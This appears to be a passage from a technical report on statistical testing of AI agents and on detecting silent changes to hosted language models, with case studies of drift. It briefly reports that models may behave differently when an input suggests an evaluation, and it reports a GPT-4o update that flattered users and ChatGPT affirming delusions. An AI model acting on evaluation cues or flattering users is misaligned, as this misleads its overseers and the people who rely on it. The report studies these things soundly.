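A developer who changes the agent's instructions may want to know whether its success rate has fallen. Chance can hide a real fall, so she has to decide how small a fall the test must detect and how often. The probability of detecting it is the test's power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, she needs

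n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

independent trials of each version. The number grows quickly for smaller differences because the difference is squared. To detect a rise in the violation rate from 0.5% to 1%, the shop would need about 4,700 trials of each version.

Bhardwaj says that detecting a fall of 10 percentage points with 90% power takes about 100 trials. That is right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the developer already knows the old version's rate exactly. If she has to measure both versions, she needs more than 200 trials of each.

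Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, because a hard task tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them varies less. In Miller's formula for this case, B becomes the variance between tasks of the difference in success rates. Suppose a third of each version's variance lies between tasks and the two versions' success rates correlate at 0.9. The developer then needs about 480 tasks with one trial per version, or 117 with five. Repeated trials help more here than they did for a single version, because pairing removes most of the variance between tasks, which repeated trials can't reduce.

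Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, apply this to agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran each task three times on an unchanged screen, then made a second set from the first of those runs and two new runs with cosmetic changes to the screen. For each set, they counted the tasks that succeeded in all three runs. With the cosmetic changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 20 more such tasks than it gained, which was statistically significant. GPT-5 lost 10 more than it gained, which was not significant.

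Their method, McNemar's test, ignores tasks whose result stayed the same. If b tasks improved and c got worse, the change is significant when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. A net loss of 20 tasks is therefore significant if 15 improved and 35 got worse, which gives 8, but not if 90 improved and 110 got worse, which gives 2. A task counts as passed only if all three runs succeed, so the test also ignores a task that falls from two successes to one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore add the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the number of successes on each task.

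### Checking results before the test is over

The error rates above hold only if the developer fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose she compares two identical versions and tests for a difference at the 5% level after each 10% of her planned trials, stopping as soon as she finds one. Her chance of a false alarm is then about 19%. If she kept adding trials and testing with no limit, she would be certain to find a "difference" eventually.

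Restarting a test after each failure also makes a pass weaker evidence. An agent with a 1% violation rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 clean trials. If the developer rewrites the instructions after every failed attempt without improving the agent, it still has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. If she also reuses the same complaints, she may end up with instructions that work only for those complaints. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should adjust prompts on one set of items and report results on another.

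Running several tests at once raises the same difficulty. With 20 independent constraints, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction. With 20 comparisons, the strongest result must be significant at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), the next at 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

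A sequential test lets the developer check the results as often as she likes. She starts with an imaginary £1 and bets, trial after trial, that the violation rate is below 1%. Each clean trial multiplies her money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each violation multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, she loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate is 1% or higher, her money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. She can therefore stop as soon as she has £20 and claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

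Her money at any point is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis she wants to reject is true. With these multipliers she reaches £20 after 373 clean trials, or after 573 clean trials and one violation. She could bet more boldly, multiplying her money by 1/0.99 after a clean trial and by zero after a violation. She would then reach £20 after 299 clean trials, just as in the zero-failure test, but a single violation would leave her with nothing left to bet. She has to choose the multipliers before she sees the results.

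Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, uses the same running total but adds a lower threshold at which the agent fails. With 5% error rates on both sides, the developer approves the agent if the total reaches 19 and rejects it if the total falls to 1/19, so two violations in the first 36 trials are enough to reject it. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2% needs about 550 trials on average, compared with 913 for a fixed test with similar guarantees. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% from Wald's test in his experiments, but elsewhere in the same report he puts it at about 50%. The saving depends on how far the agent's true violation rate is from the limit.

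E-values also suit tests that have no planned end. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to combine evidence from repeated checks of a hosted model. Its system needed 18 checks to detect a change after the temperature was lowered from 0.7 to 0.6.

### What the trials leave open

A random sample can miss an entire kind of input. If one customer in 1,000 writes in a way that always triggers a premature refund, a sample of 598 complaints has a 55% chance of including no such customer. The shop's claim of "at most 0.5%" would still be true, since these customers add only 0.1 percentage points to the average, but the shop would make about one premature refund a day to them. Behaviour in a test can also differ from behaviour in real use. The International Network's guidance warns that models may behave differently when something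 in the input suggests an evaluation.

Some failures are too rare to observe directly. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. For each of several hundred test queries, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then fit a straight line to the ten queries with the highest p, on a scale where a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

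For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least e⁻¹², or 6 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e⁻⁹, or 1 in 8,000. This tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from 12 to 9. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 5.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a p of about 0.6%. The developer can make this forecast even if no answer in the test was harmful.

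Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method also assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

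In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated p from the model's token probabilities. An API customer may be unable to do this, because some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not return those probabilities. The alternative is to sample each query many times, and measuring a p of 6 in a million would take hundreds of thousands of samples.

Finally, the results apply only to the system that produced them. Suppose the shop's developer spreads her 598 clean trials evenly over 5, 6 and 7 October, and the provider changes the serving stack on the night of the 6th. Only about 200 of the trials come from the system now in service, and they support a limit of 1.5%, three times what the shop allows.

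## What counts as drift, and the documented cases

If the provider changes the serving stack overnight, the shop's developer wants to know whether her agent behaves differently. Let Pₜ(y | x, s) be the probability that an endpoint returns reply y to request x under settings s at time t. For a given request and settings, the endpoint has drifted if this distribution differs between two dates.

The definition of drift also covers improvements and harmless differences, such as new wording that doesn't change the violation rate. A regression is drift that makes the system worse on a requirement it used to meet. Nobody can observe the whole distribution of replies, so a tester tracks a few features, such as the replies' length or how often they break a rule, and can make claims only about those features.

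Taken literally, the definition counts almost every hosted model as drifting several times a day, because batch sizes affect rounding and rise and fall with the working day. The developer can correct for this by spreading her trials over the same hours on each date, so that both samples contain the same daily cycle.

### What can look like drift

Sampling causes many false alarms. Suppose the agent broke the refund rule once in 200 trials in September and four times in 200 trials in October. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, at least four of the five violations would have fallen in October 19% of the time (6/32), because each would have been equally likely to fall in either month.

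Comparing individual replies is even more misleading. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) sent GPT-5.6 Luna the same prompts about moral dilemmas three to fourteen days apart, at a temperature of 1. The answers matched 85.6% of the time, but a model that hadn't changed would match itself about as often if it gave its preferred answer to each prompt 92% of the time. Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

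A tester can subtract the disagreement that sampling alone produces. For a question with a fixed set of answers, let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities of answer i on the earlier and the later date. One answer from each date will disagree with probability 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ. Two answers from the earlier date will disagree with probability 1 − Σ pᵢ², and two from the later date with probability 1 − Σ qᵢ². Subtracting the average of the two same-date rates from the rate between dates leaves

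½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To estimate it, the tester has to ask each question at least twice on each date.

The shop's violation rate can also change without any drift if customers send a different mix of messages. The developer can rule this out by replaying stored requests, but each replayed request has to match the original character for character. Harnesses often insert today's date or the customer's latest orders into the prompt, so a conversation that looks the same to her may produce a different prompt. She also has to keep her own instructions, tool descriptions and recorded tool results fixed.

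### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.1. The paper's current text includes these results for GPT-4.

| Test | What was counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
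| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Short programs | Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Questions needing several lookups, put to an agent | Exact answers | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

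GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. Its accuracy on the prime-number questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some of the changes were probably deliberate. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June, which would explain why it answered fewer sensitive questions.

An overall score can change little even when many answers change. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version may therefore have corrected up to 4% of the answers and introduced errors in up to 8%. A clinic that relied on one of the newly wrong answers would have noticed a much larger change than the score suggests.

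Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave different answers to the same question. When they asked each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey's 1,506 questions twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers differed. Subtracting the average of the two within-version rates leaves about 22 percentage points that sampling does not explain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these within-version rates as the closest published counterpart of its own null test, which compares a system with itself. It also notes that this study and several later ones do not state their resolution, the smallest change they could have detected.

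If two identical versions each answer every question once and get about half right, their scores could differ by chance by up to about 4 points on the 1,000 number questions and about 20 points on the 50 programming problems. The falls of 33 and 42 points in the table are well beyond these limits.

These differences could exist without either snapshot changing. The drift affected customers who used an alias while OpenAI moved it from one version to the next. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded this in *ChatLog*. From March 2023 they sent 1,000 questions to `gpt-3.5-turbo` every day, three times each to average out the randomness of sampling, and compared the answers with reference answers written by people. One measure, the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in the reference, averaged 0.282 until 23 March, 0.296 from 24 March and 0.246 from 28 June.

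Between those dates the measure was almost flat. When Tu and colleagues split each of the two later periods in half, they found no significant difference between the halves. The model behind the alias had changed in steps, each within about a day. Tu and colleagues note that the dates fit OpenAI's practice of updating the API about two weeks after a version change. A study with only two test dates, such as that of Chen and colleagues, cannot distinguish a step from a gradual change. After a step, the shop's old test results are out of date all at once, but new results may then remain valid for months.

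### Behaviour and capability

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that the first version of the study by Chen and colleagues showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but no loss of capability, although many readers took it as proof that the model had become less able. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models acquire most of their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is not repeated for the same model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, happens regularly and can change how a model responds while leaving its capabilities largely intact.

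Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest criticism was that the paper's first version tested whether models could identify primes using 500 numbers that were all prime. Always answering "prime" would have scored 100%, and always answering "composite" would have scored zero. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and so had been equally bad at the task both times.

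Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June result confirms what Narayanan and Kapoor reported. GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and was right about 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. (The study gives the total as 99.7%, but its two parts, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) The March result seems harder to reconcile with their account. If GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime", it would have scored about 50%. To score 84%, it must have recognised at least 68% of the composites.

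However, the two groups used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, of which 67% are even or end in 5. A model that answered "prime" whenever the last digit was 1, 3, 7 or 9 would get every prime and 67% of the composites right, and score 84% overall. The March score is therefore what one would expect from a model that checked only the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts of this kind, which removes about 95% of the composites in that range.

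This does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March replies and found the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. In another reply, GPT-4 wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that in one typical reply it listed the possible divisors and then gave the answer without dividing by any of them. The revised score does not show that GPT-4 could test for primes in March and had lost the ability by June.

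It does show a large change in behaviour. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, in replies averaging 638 characters. In June it skipped the steps and gave only an answer, averaging 4 characters. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the March version's advantage depended on following that instruction. To show that a capability had disappeared, a tester would have to try other prompts, worked examples and settings, and find that none restored it.

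The programming result shows the same distinction more clearly. The prompt asked for the code only, but in June GPT-4 wrapped its programs in the marks that make code display neatly on a web page, which stopped them from running. This accounts for the fall from 52% to 10%. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed. With 50 problems, a rise of 18 points could be chance, but there is no sign that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

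When a checker is strict, a trivial change in format can greatly change the measured success rate. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, and in the failures that Chen and colleagues describe, the model had capitalised the word inside the brackets. The 1.2% in the table for questions put to an agent has a similar explanation. In March the model sometimes found the right answer but didn't give it in a format that the agent's software could read.

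The objection affects how we explain the violation of a behavioural constraint, but not whether the constraint was violated. If the shop's software reads refund commands in a fixed format and the model starts adding text around them, customers stop getting refunds, however capable the model is. The developer still needs to know which kind of change has occurred, because a new instruction or a more tolerant parser may repair a change in behaviour, but a lost capability requires a different model.

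### What "the same model" means

Whether a model has changed depends on whether one identifies it by its name, its weights or its behaviour. These usually change together, but in several documented cases they did not.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them excessively. The company rolled the update back after a week (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*). The model's name stayed the same throughout. Tests on two dates can miss a change that happens between them. If the rollback fully restored the earlier version, a tester who ran trials at the beginning of April and again in May would have found no drift, although users had a noticeably different chatbot for a week.

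Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. In a September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic traced several weeks of degraded replies to three faults in its serving stack. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third sometimes caused the software that selects the most likely tokens to leave out the most likely one. Customers who had tested Claude in July were using the same weights in late August, but their test results no longer described the replies they were getting.

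A fault that affects a small share of requests is hard to find by testing. Suppose the shop's agent breaks the refund rule in 0.5% of normal conversations but in 10% of those that reach a faulty server. If 0.8% of conversations reach one, the overall violation rate is 0.992 × 0.5% + 0.008 × 10%, or 0.58%, and it would take tens of thousands of trials to distinguish that from 0.5%. If 16% of conversations reach a faulty server, the rate is 2.0%, and about a thousand trials would be enough to detect the difference.

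Changes to a harness can look like changes to a model. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, believed that the underlying model had become worse. Anthropic said the cause was three changes it had made to Claude Code itself, and that its API was unaffected. If so, the users were right that the product had changed but wrong about which part, and a shop that called the same model through the API would have seen no drift. This account comes from the provider, but a customer with stored requests could have checked it by replaying them through the API, since a change confined to the harness would not affect the replies.

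For a rule about refunds, "the same model" means the same whole system handling the conversation, including the endpoint and the harness. The weights matter when somebody has to find the cause or decide who should fix it. Two people can give opposite, true answers about whether "the model" has changed if they don't specify which of these they mean.

Customers often cannot find out which part changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine providers. All nine offered versioned names through their APIs, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek has offered the name `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024, but has pointed it to several successive versions.

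*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of hosted models, distinguishes product drift from version drift. Product drift is the replacement or withdrawal of a model, and providers publish the dates in changelogs and on deprecation pages. Version drift is a change in how a provider serves an unchanged model. Providers acknowledge that this can happen but do not publish the dates. The model's reply, where an auditor would most easily notice drift, does not indicate either kind.

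### A reversal in two months

Kirgis and colleagues reported one of the largest changes in a model's behaviour while its name stayed the same. They studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders scored each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In early October 2025 they ran 14 such conversations with ChatGPT-5 through an API and compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, a public benchmark, for the same 14 opening messages.

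In August, the harmful behaviours outweighed the helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, the helpful ones were ahead by a margin that Kirgis and colleagues describe as similar in size. A language model graded both sets of conversations. Two human graders, who scored only the October set, also rated the helpful behaviours higher, but by a much smaller margin, with an average intensity of 5.05 against 1.95 for the harmful ones, a ratio of 2.6.

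Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A change in the grader or the simulated user is also unlikely, because the results for ChatGPT-4o, obtained the same way on both dates, stayed about the same. That comparison does not rule out a fault or a difference in set-up that affected only the newer model. The October requests went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to providers.

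The most likely explanation is an ordinary update. Kirgis and colleagues tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. In mid-October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which fits the direction of the change. Kirgis and colleagues write that the behaviour changed although the version had remained the same, but they can't infer from the alias that the version was the same. Their result is good evidence that an audit of an alias can become obsolete within two months, but not that any snapshot itself changed.

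### Exact zeros from a pinned GPT-4o

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a snapshot changed. The experiment used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as a judge. In each round, an agent picked one of 11 prompting strategies by weighted random choice. Another model wrote one reply with that strategy and one with a standard strategy, and GPT-4o chose the better one. A win raised the picked strategy's weight, and a loss lowered it.

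Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task would carry over to another. Let w be the weights after training on the second kind alone, and w′ the weights after training on the first kind and then the second. The coupling coefficient is

γ = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

which is zero only if the two sets of weights are identical. In eight runs in May 2026, training on text tasks before visual ones gave an average γ of 1.18, with a range from 0.74 to 1.74. In eight runs in June, γ was 0.00 every time. Liu calls a silent update of GPT-4o the only plausible explanation and reports a p-value below 0.0001.

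The p-value shows that the two batches differ but not why, and the zeros suggest a different cause. The agent picked its strategies at random, so even a judge that had come to reject every one would have lowered different weights in different runs, and γ would have been small but not zero. The simplest way to get exactly zero is for the weights never to move. That would happen if the calls to the judge failed, or the software could not read the verdicts, and the program carried on without an update.

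Other results in the same paper support this reading. With other judges, 83% of 30 runs on a Qwen model and 97% of 30 on a DeepSeek model also gave zero. A fault in shared software would explain zeros from several companies' models more simply than a separate change at each company. In a further analysis, Liu treated a GPT-4o result consisting of zeros as a data artefact and excluded it. The strongest evidence is a rerun on 27 June, which reached the same snapshot through a different intermediary and gave an average γ of 0.99 for text before visual tasks. If a silent update had caused the zeros, it must have been undone within weeks or affected only one route to the model.

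Liu takes the rerun as confirmation that the effect is real, and that may well be right, but the rerun also counts against the claim that OpenAI had changed the snapshot. The stored replies from June could settle the matter. If they contain readable verdicts from GPT-4o, the judge was working and the zeros need another explanation. Errors or blanks would mean that there was no drift.

### Thirty days of political judgements

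*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) records daily changes more carefully. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions of American presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 imaginary reforms from 1 to 5. He put each set of questions to each chatbot twice a day, one right after the other. He used the ordinary chat websites, where the operator controls the instructions and tools, and the displayed name does not identify a pinned snapshot. The results therefore do not test any promise a provider makes about its API.

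The second run each day measures the noise. On the presidential actions, two runs of a chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20. Vasilyev considers question order the most likely cause of this extra difference. He shuffled the questions every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs, so runs on different days received different prompts. His design cannot fully separate the effect of the order from any overnight drift.

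After that first jump, the differences grew slowly. For every chatbot except Mistral's, answers 25 days apart differed by 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart. Question order cannot explain this growth, because the questions were reshuffled every day. Web search could explain it, since the chatbots could read the news, midterm elections were approaching, and Vasilyev did not control whether they searched. If the news changed the answers, the chatbots' surroundings drifted, but the chatbots themselves may not have. If an operator made its chatbot search more often, that would be a change in the service. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

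The study also found three abrupt changes that the news does not explain well. The clearest was at Mistral, which moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September. The chatbot's average stated confidence in its scores on the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments on them grew from 31 to 90 characters. Confidence was lower and comments were longer on every day after the move than on any day before it. Mistral's release notes describe the migration but do not identify the model behind the new service.

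Claude Sonnet 5 changed back and forth. When Vasilyev asked for its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), it usually gave January 2026, but on six days in September it gave August. On those six days its comments were also about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. For one day in the middle of that period, the cutoff answer and the other measures all returned to their usual values. A model's answers about itself don't reliably identify it, but news reports are very unlikely to make the cutoff, the length and the ratings switch together for a day. Vasilyev infers that a different model or configuration was answering under the same name.

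The third case has no such marker. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral answers at both effort settings tested. The share of presidential actions it scored as zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev picked out the unusual days by looking at the data, which makes any test based on them suspect, so he compared all the days before the release with all the days from it onward and found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures.

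An unlucky shuffle of the questions is also unlikely to be the explanation. If five odd days were scattered at random among the 30, all five would fall in the nine days before the release about once in 1,100 times. These calculations assume that the days are independent. A fault lasting several days would break that assumption, but it would also be a change in the service. The published instructions for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause is unknown.

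### When the provider's documents give no answer

Changes under a pinned API name are the hardest to explain, because the provider has said that the weights are fixed. Huang reports one such change under a name from the Claude 4.6 generation and suggests that a policy rather than a capability may have changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* reports that repeated fairness tests on `gpt-4.1` gave results consistent with version drift. OpenAI's documents mention no change in how it served the model between those tests, so the audit treats drift as a possible but unconfirmed explanation.

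## Detecting a change from outside

A customer who suspects a provider has changed a model can compare today's replies with replies she recorded earlier. A two-sample test checks whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

Suppose the shop's developer recorded 250 replies in September and collects 250 more to the same prompts in October. She chooses a measure of the distance between two sets of replies and calculates it for these two. She then pools the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of 250 and calculates the distance between the groups. She repeats this shuffle 1,000 times. If nothing has changed, the real distance should be typical of the shuffled ones. If only three shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.3% and chance is a poor explanation. Statisticians call this procedure a permutation test.

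The main methods differ in what they record from each reply. That determines what access they need, what they cost and how small a change they can detect.

### Comparing sampled texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure distance with a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two replies are. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2E[k(old, new)]

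where each E is an average over pairs of replies to the same prompt. The MMD is zero if replies from different dates are as similar as replies from the same date.

The simplest kernel gives 1 to identical replies and 0 to all others. If a prompt has a fixed set of answers, with old probabilities pᵢ and new ones qᵢ, the MMD with this kernel is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², twice the excess disagreement derived in the previous section. This kernel works for short answers, but two long sampled replies almost never match word for word, so all three averages are close to zero and the test has nothing to compare. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two replies have the same token.

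With their kernel, the MMD misses some changes because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model answered "yes, refund" half the time and "no, wait" the other half, and after an update it answers "yes, wait" and "no, refund" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models whose weights were stored in fewer bits (quantisation) or whose output carried a hidden statistical watermark. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore detect a change without knowing what the provider trained the model to do.

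In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, using the published weights as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of those weights. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and Liang, a co-author, discloses that he co-founded that company.

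Other tests compare different features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measures properties such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. It compares the distribution of each with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for differences between two whole distributions, and corrects for running many tests at once. Testing each property separately can show the tester which one changed. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an agent's choice of tools. Its distance is the squared difference between the old and new frequencies of each choice, so the shop could use it to compare how often its agent asks, escalates or refunds in fixed situations.

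An auditor who can run the original model can also use the rank-based uniformity test that *DiFR* (2025) describes. She draws one reply from the API and typically 100 from her own copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the API's reply among them. If the API serves the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test requires the model's logits, so it works for open-weight models but not for GPT or Claude.

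### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Estimating a token's probability by counting sampled tokens takes many samples. A tester needs about 3,800 on each date to distinguish a probability of 90% from one of 88%, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the API returns log-probabilities, every reply contains the logarithm of the probability, apart from numerical noise.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test whether a model has changed by sending it a single letter, "x". They request one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and repeat the request several times in each of two periods. They average each token's log-probability over each period, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens. They use a permutation test to compute a p-value for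 the result. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. In that case, they assign it the lowest log-probability in the reply, because its real value cannot be higher.

The sensitivity test used 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. Each method's score is the probability that the distance is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a short algebra exam 0.878, and model equality testing 0.670. The first two scores are within each other's margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending every prompt once an hour for a year would cost 14 cents for log-probability tracking, $332 for the exam, and $146 for model equality testing.

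The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict rule. They flagged a change only if the distance between consecutive 24-reply windows was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. The study's figures show 34 changes in about 31 endpoint-years at the seven companies that served open-weight models, or roughly 1.1 a year per endpoint. They show three in about 11 endpoint-years at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, or roughly 0.3 a year per endpoint. None of the three was at OpenAI, although the strict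 rule would have missed small changes.

Published weights therefore do not guarantee a stable service, since each company that hosts them can quantise them or change its serving stack.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers whether they had made the changes found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the 37 remain suspected changes.

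### Why near-ties are sensitive

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity without log-probabilities by looking for "border inputs", on which the model is almost undecided between two tokens.

With two candidate tokens, softmax gives the leading one a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

where g is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. In an exact tie, g is 0 and p is 50%. Suppose a slight change to the model moves g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 1/(1 + e^−0.01), or 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.01, g/T is 1 and p becomes 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. With 80% power, a tester would need about 630,000 samples on each date to detect the change at the higher temperature, but only about 66 at the lower one.

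More generally, a small shift d in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)d/T. Lowering the temperature increases 1/T, but it also pushes p towards 0 or 1 unless the scores are tied. If the gap is 1 and the temperature is 0.01, the second token has a probability of about e^−100, and a shift of 0.01 has no visible effect. So as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity grows without limit for tied inputs and vanishes for all others.

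Low-precision arithmetic rounds nearby scores to the same number, so exact ties occur far more often than they would if scores could take any value. Batch effects can also change which of two close scores is higher. To find inputs whose top scores are tied or close, Chauvin and colleagues send random one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep five that produce more than one answer. They sample each of the five 50 times to record a reference, and three times at every later check.

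The distance for each input is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each answer. The overall distance is the average over the five inputs. If a 50:50 split collapses to a single answer, the distance is 0.5. Three samples from an unchanged 50:50 split all agree a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five inputs at once in only about one check in 1,000, so using several inputs prevents many false alarms.

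On a similar set of altered models, the method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues found near-ties on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that Together AI had begun sending requests for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January 2026.

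Near-ties are specific to a model, so a tester may have to search for new ones after each change. The search costs less than a cent per endpoint.

### Comparing embedded responses over time

Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every model. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests per check and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the old replies X and the new replies Y:

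2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

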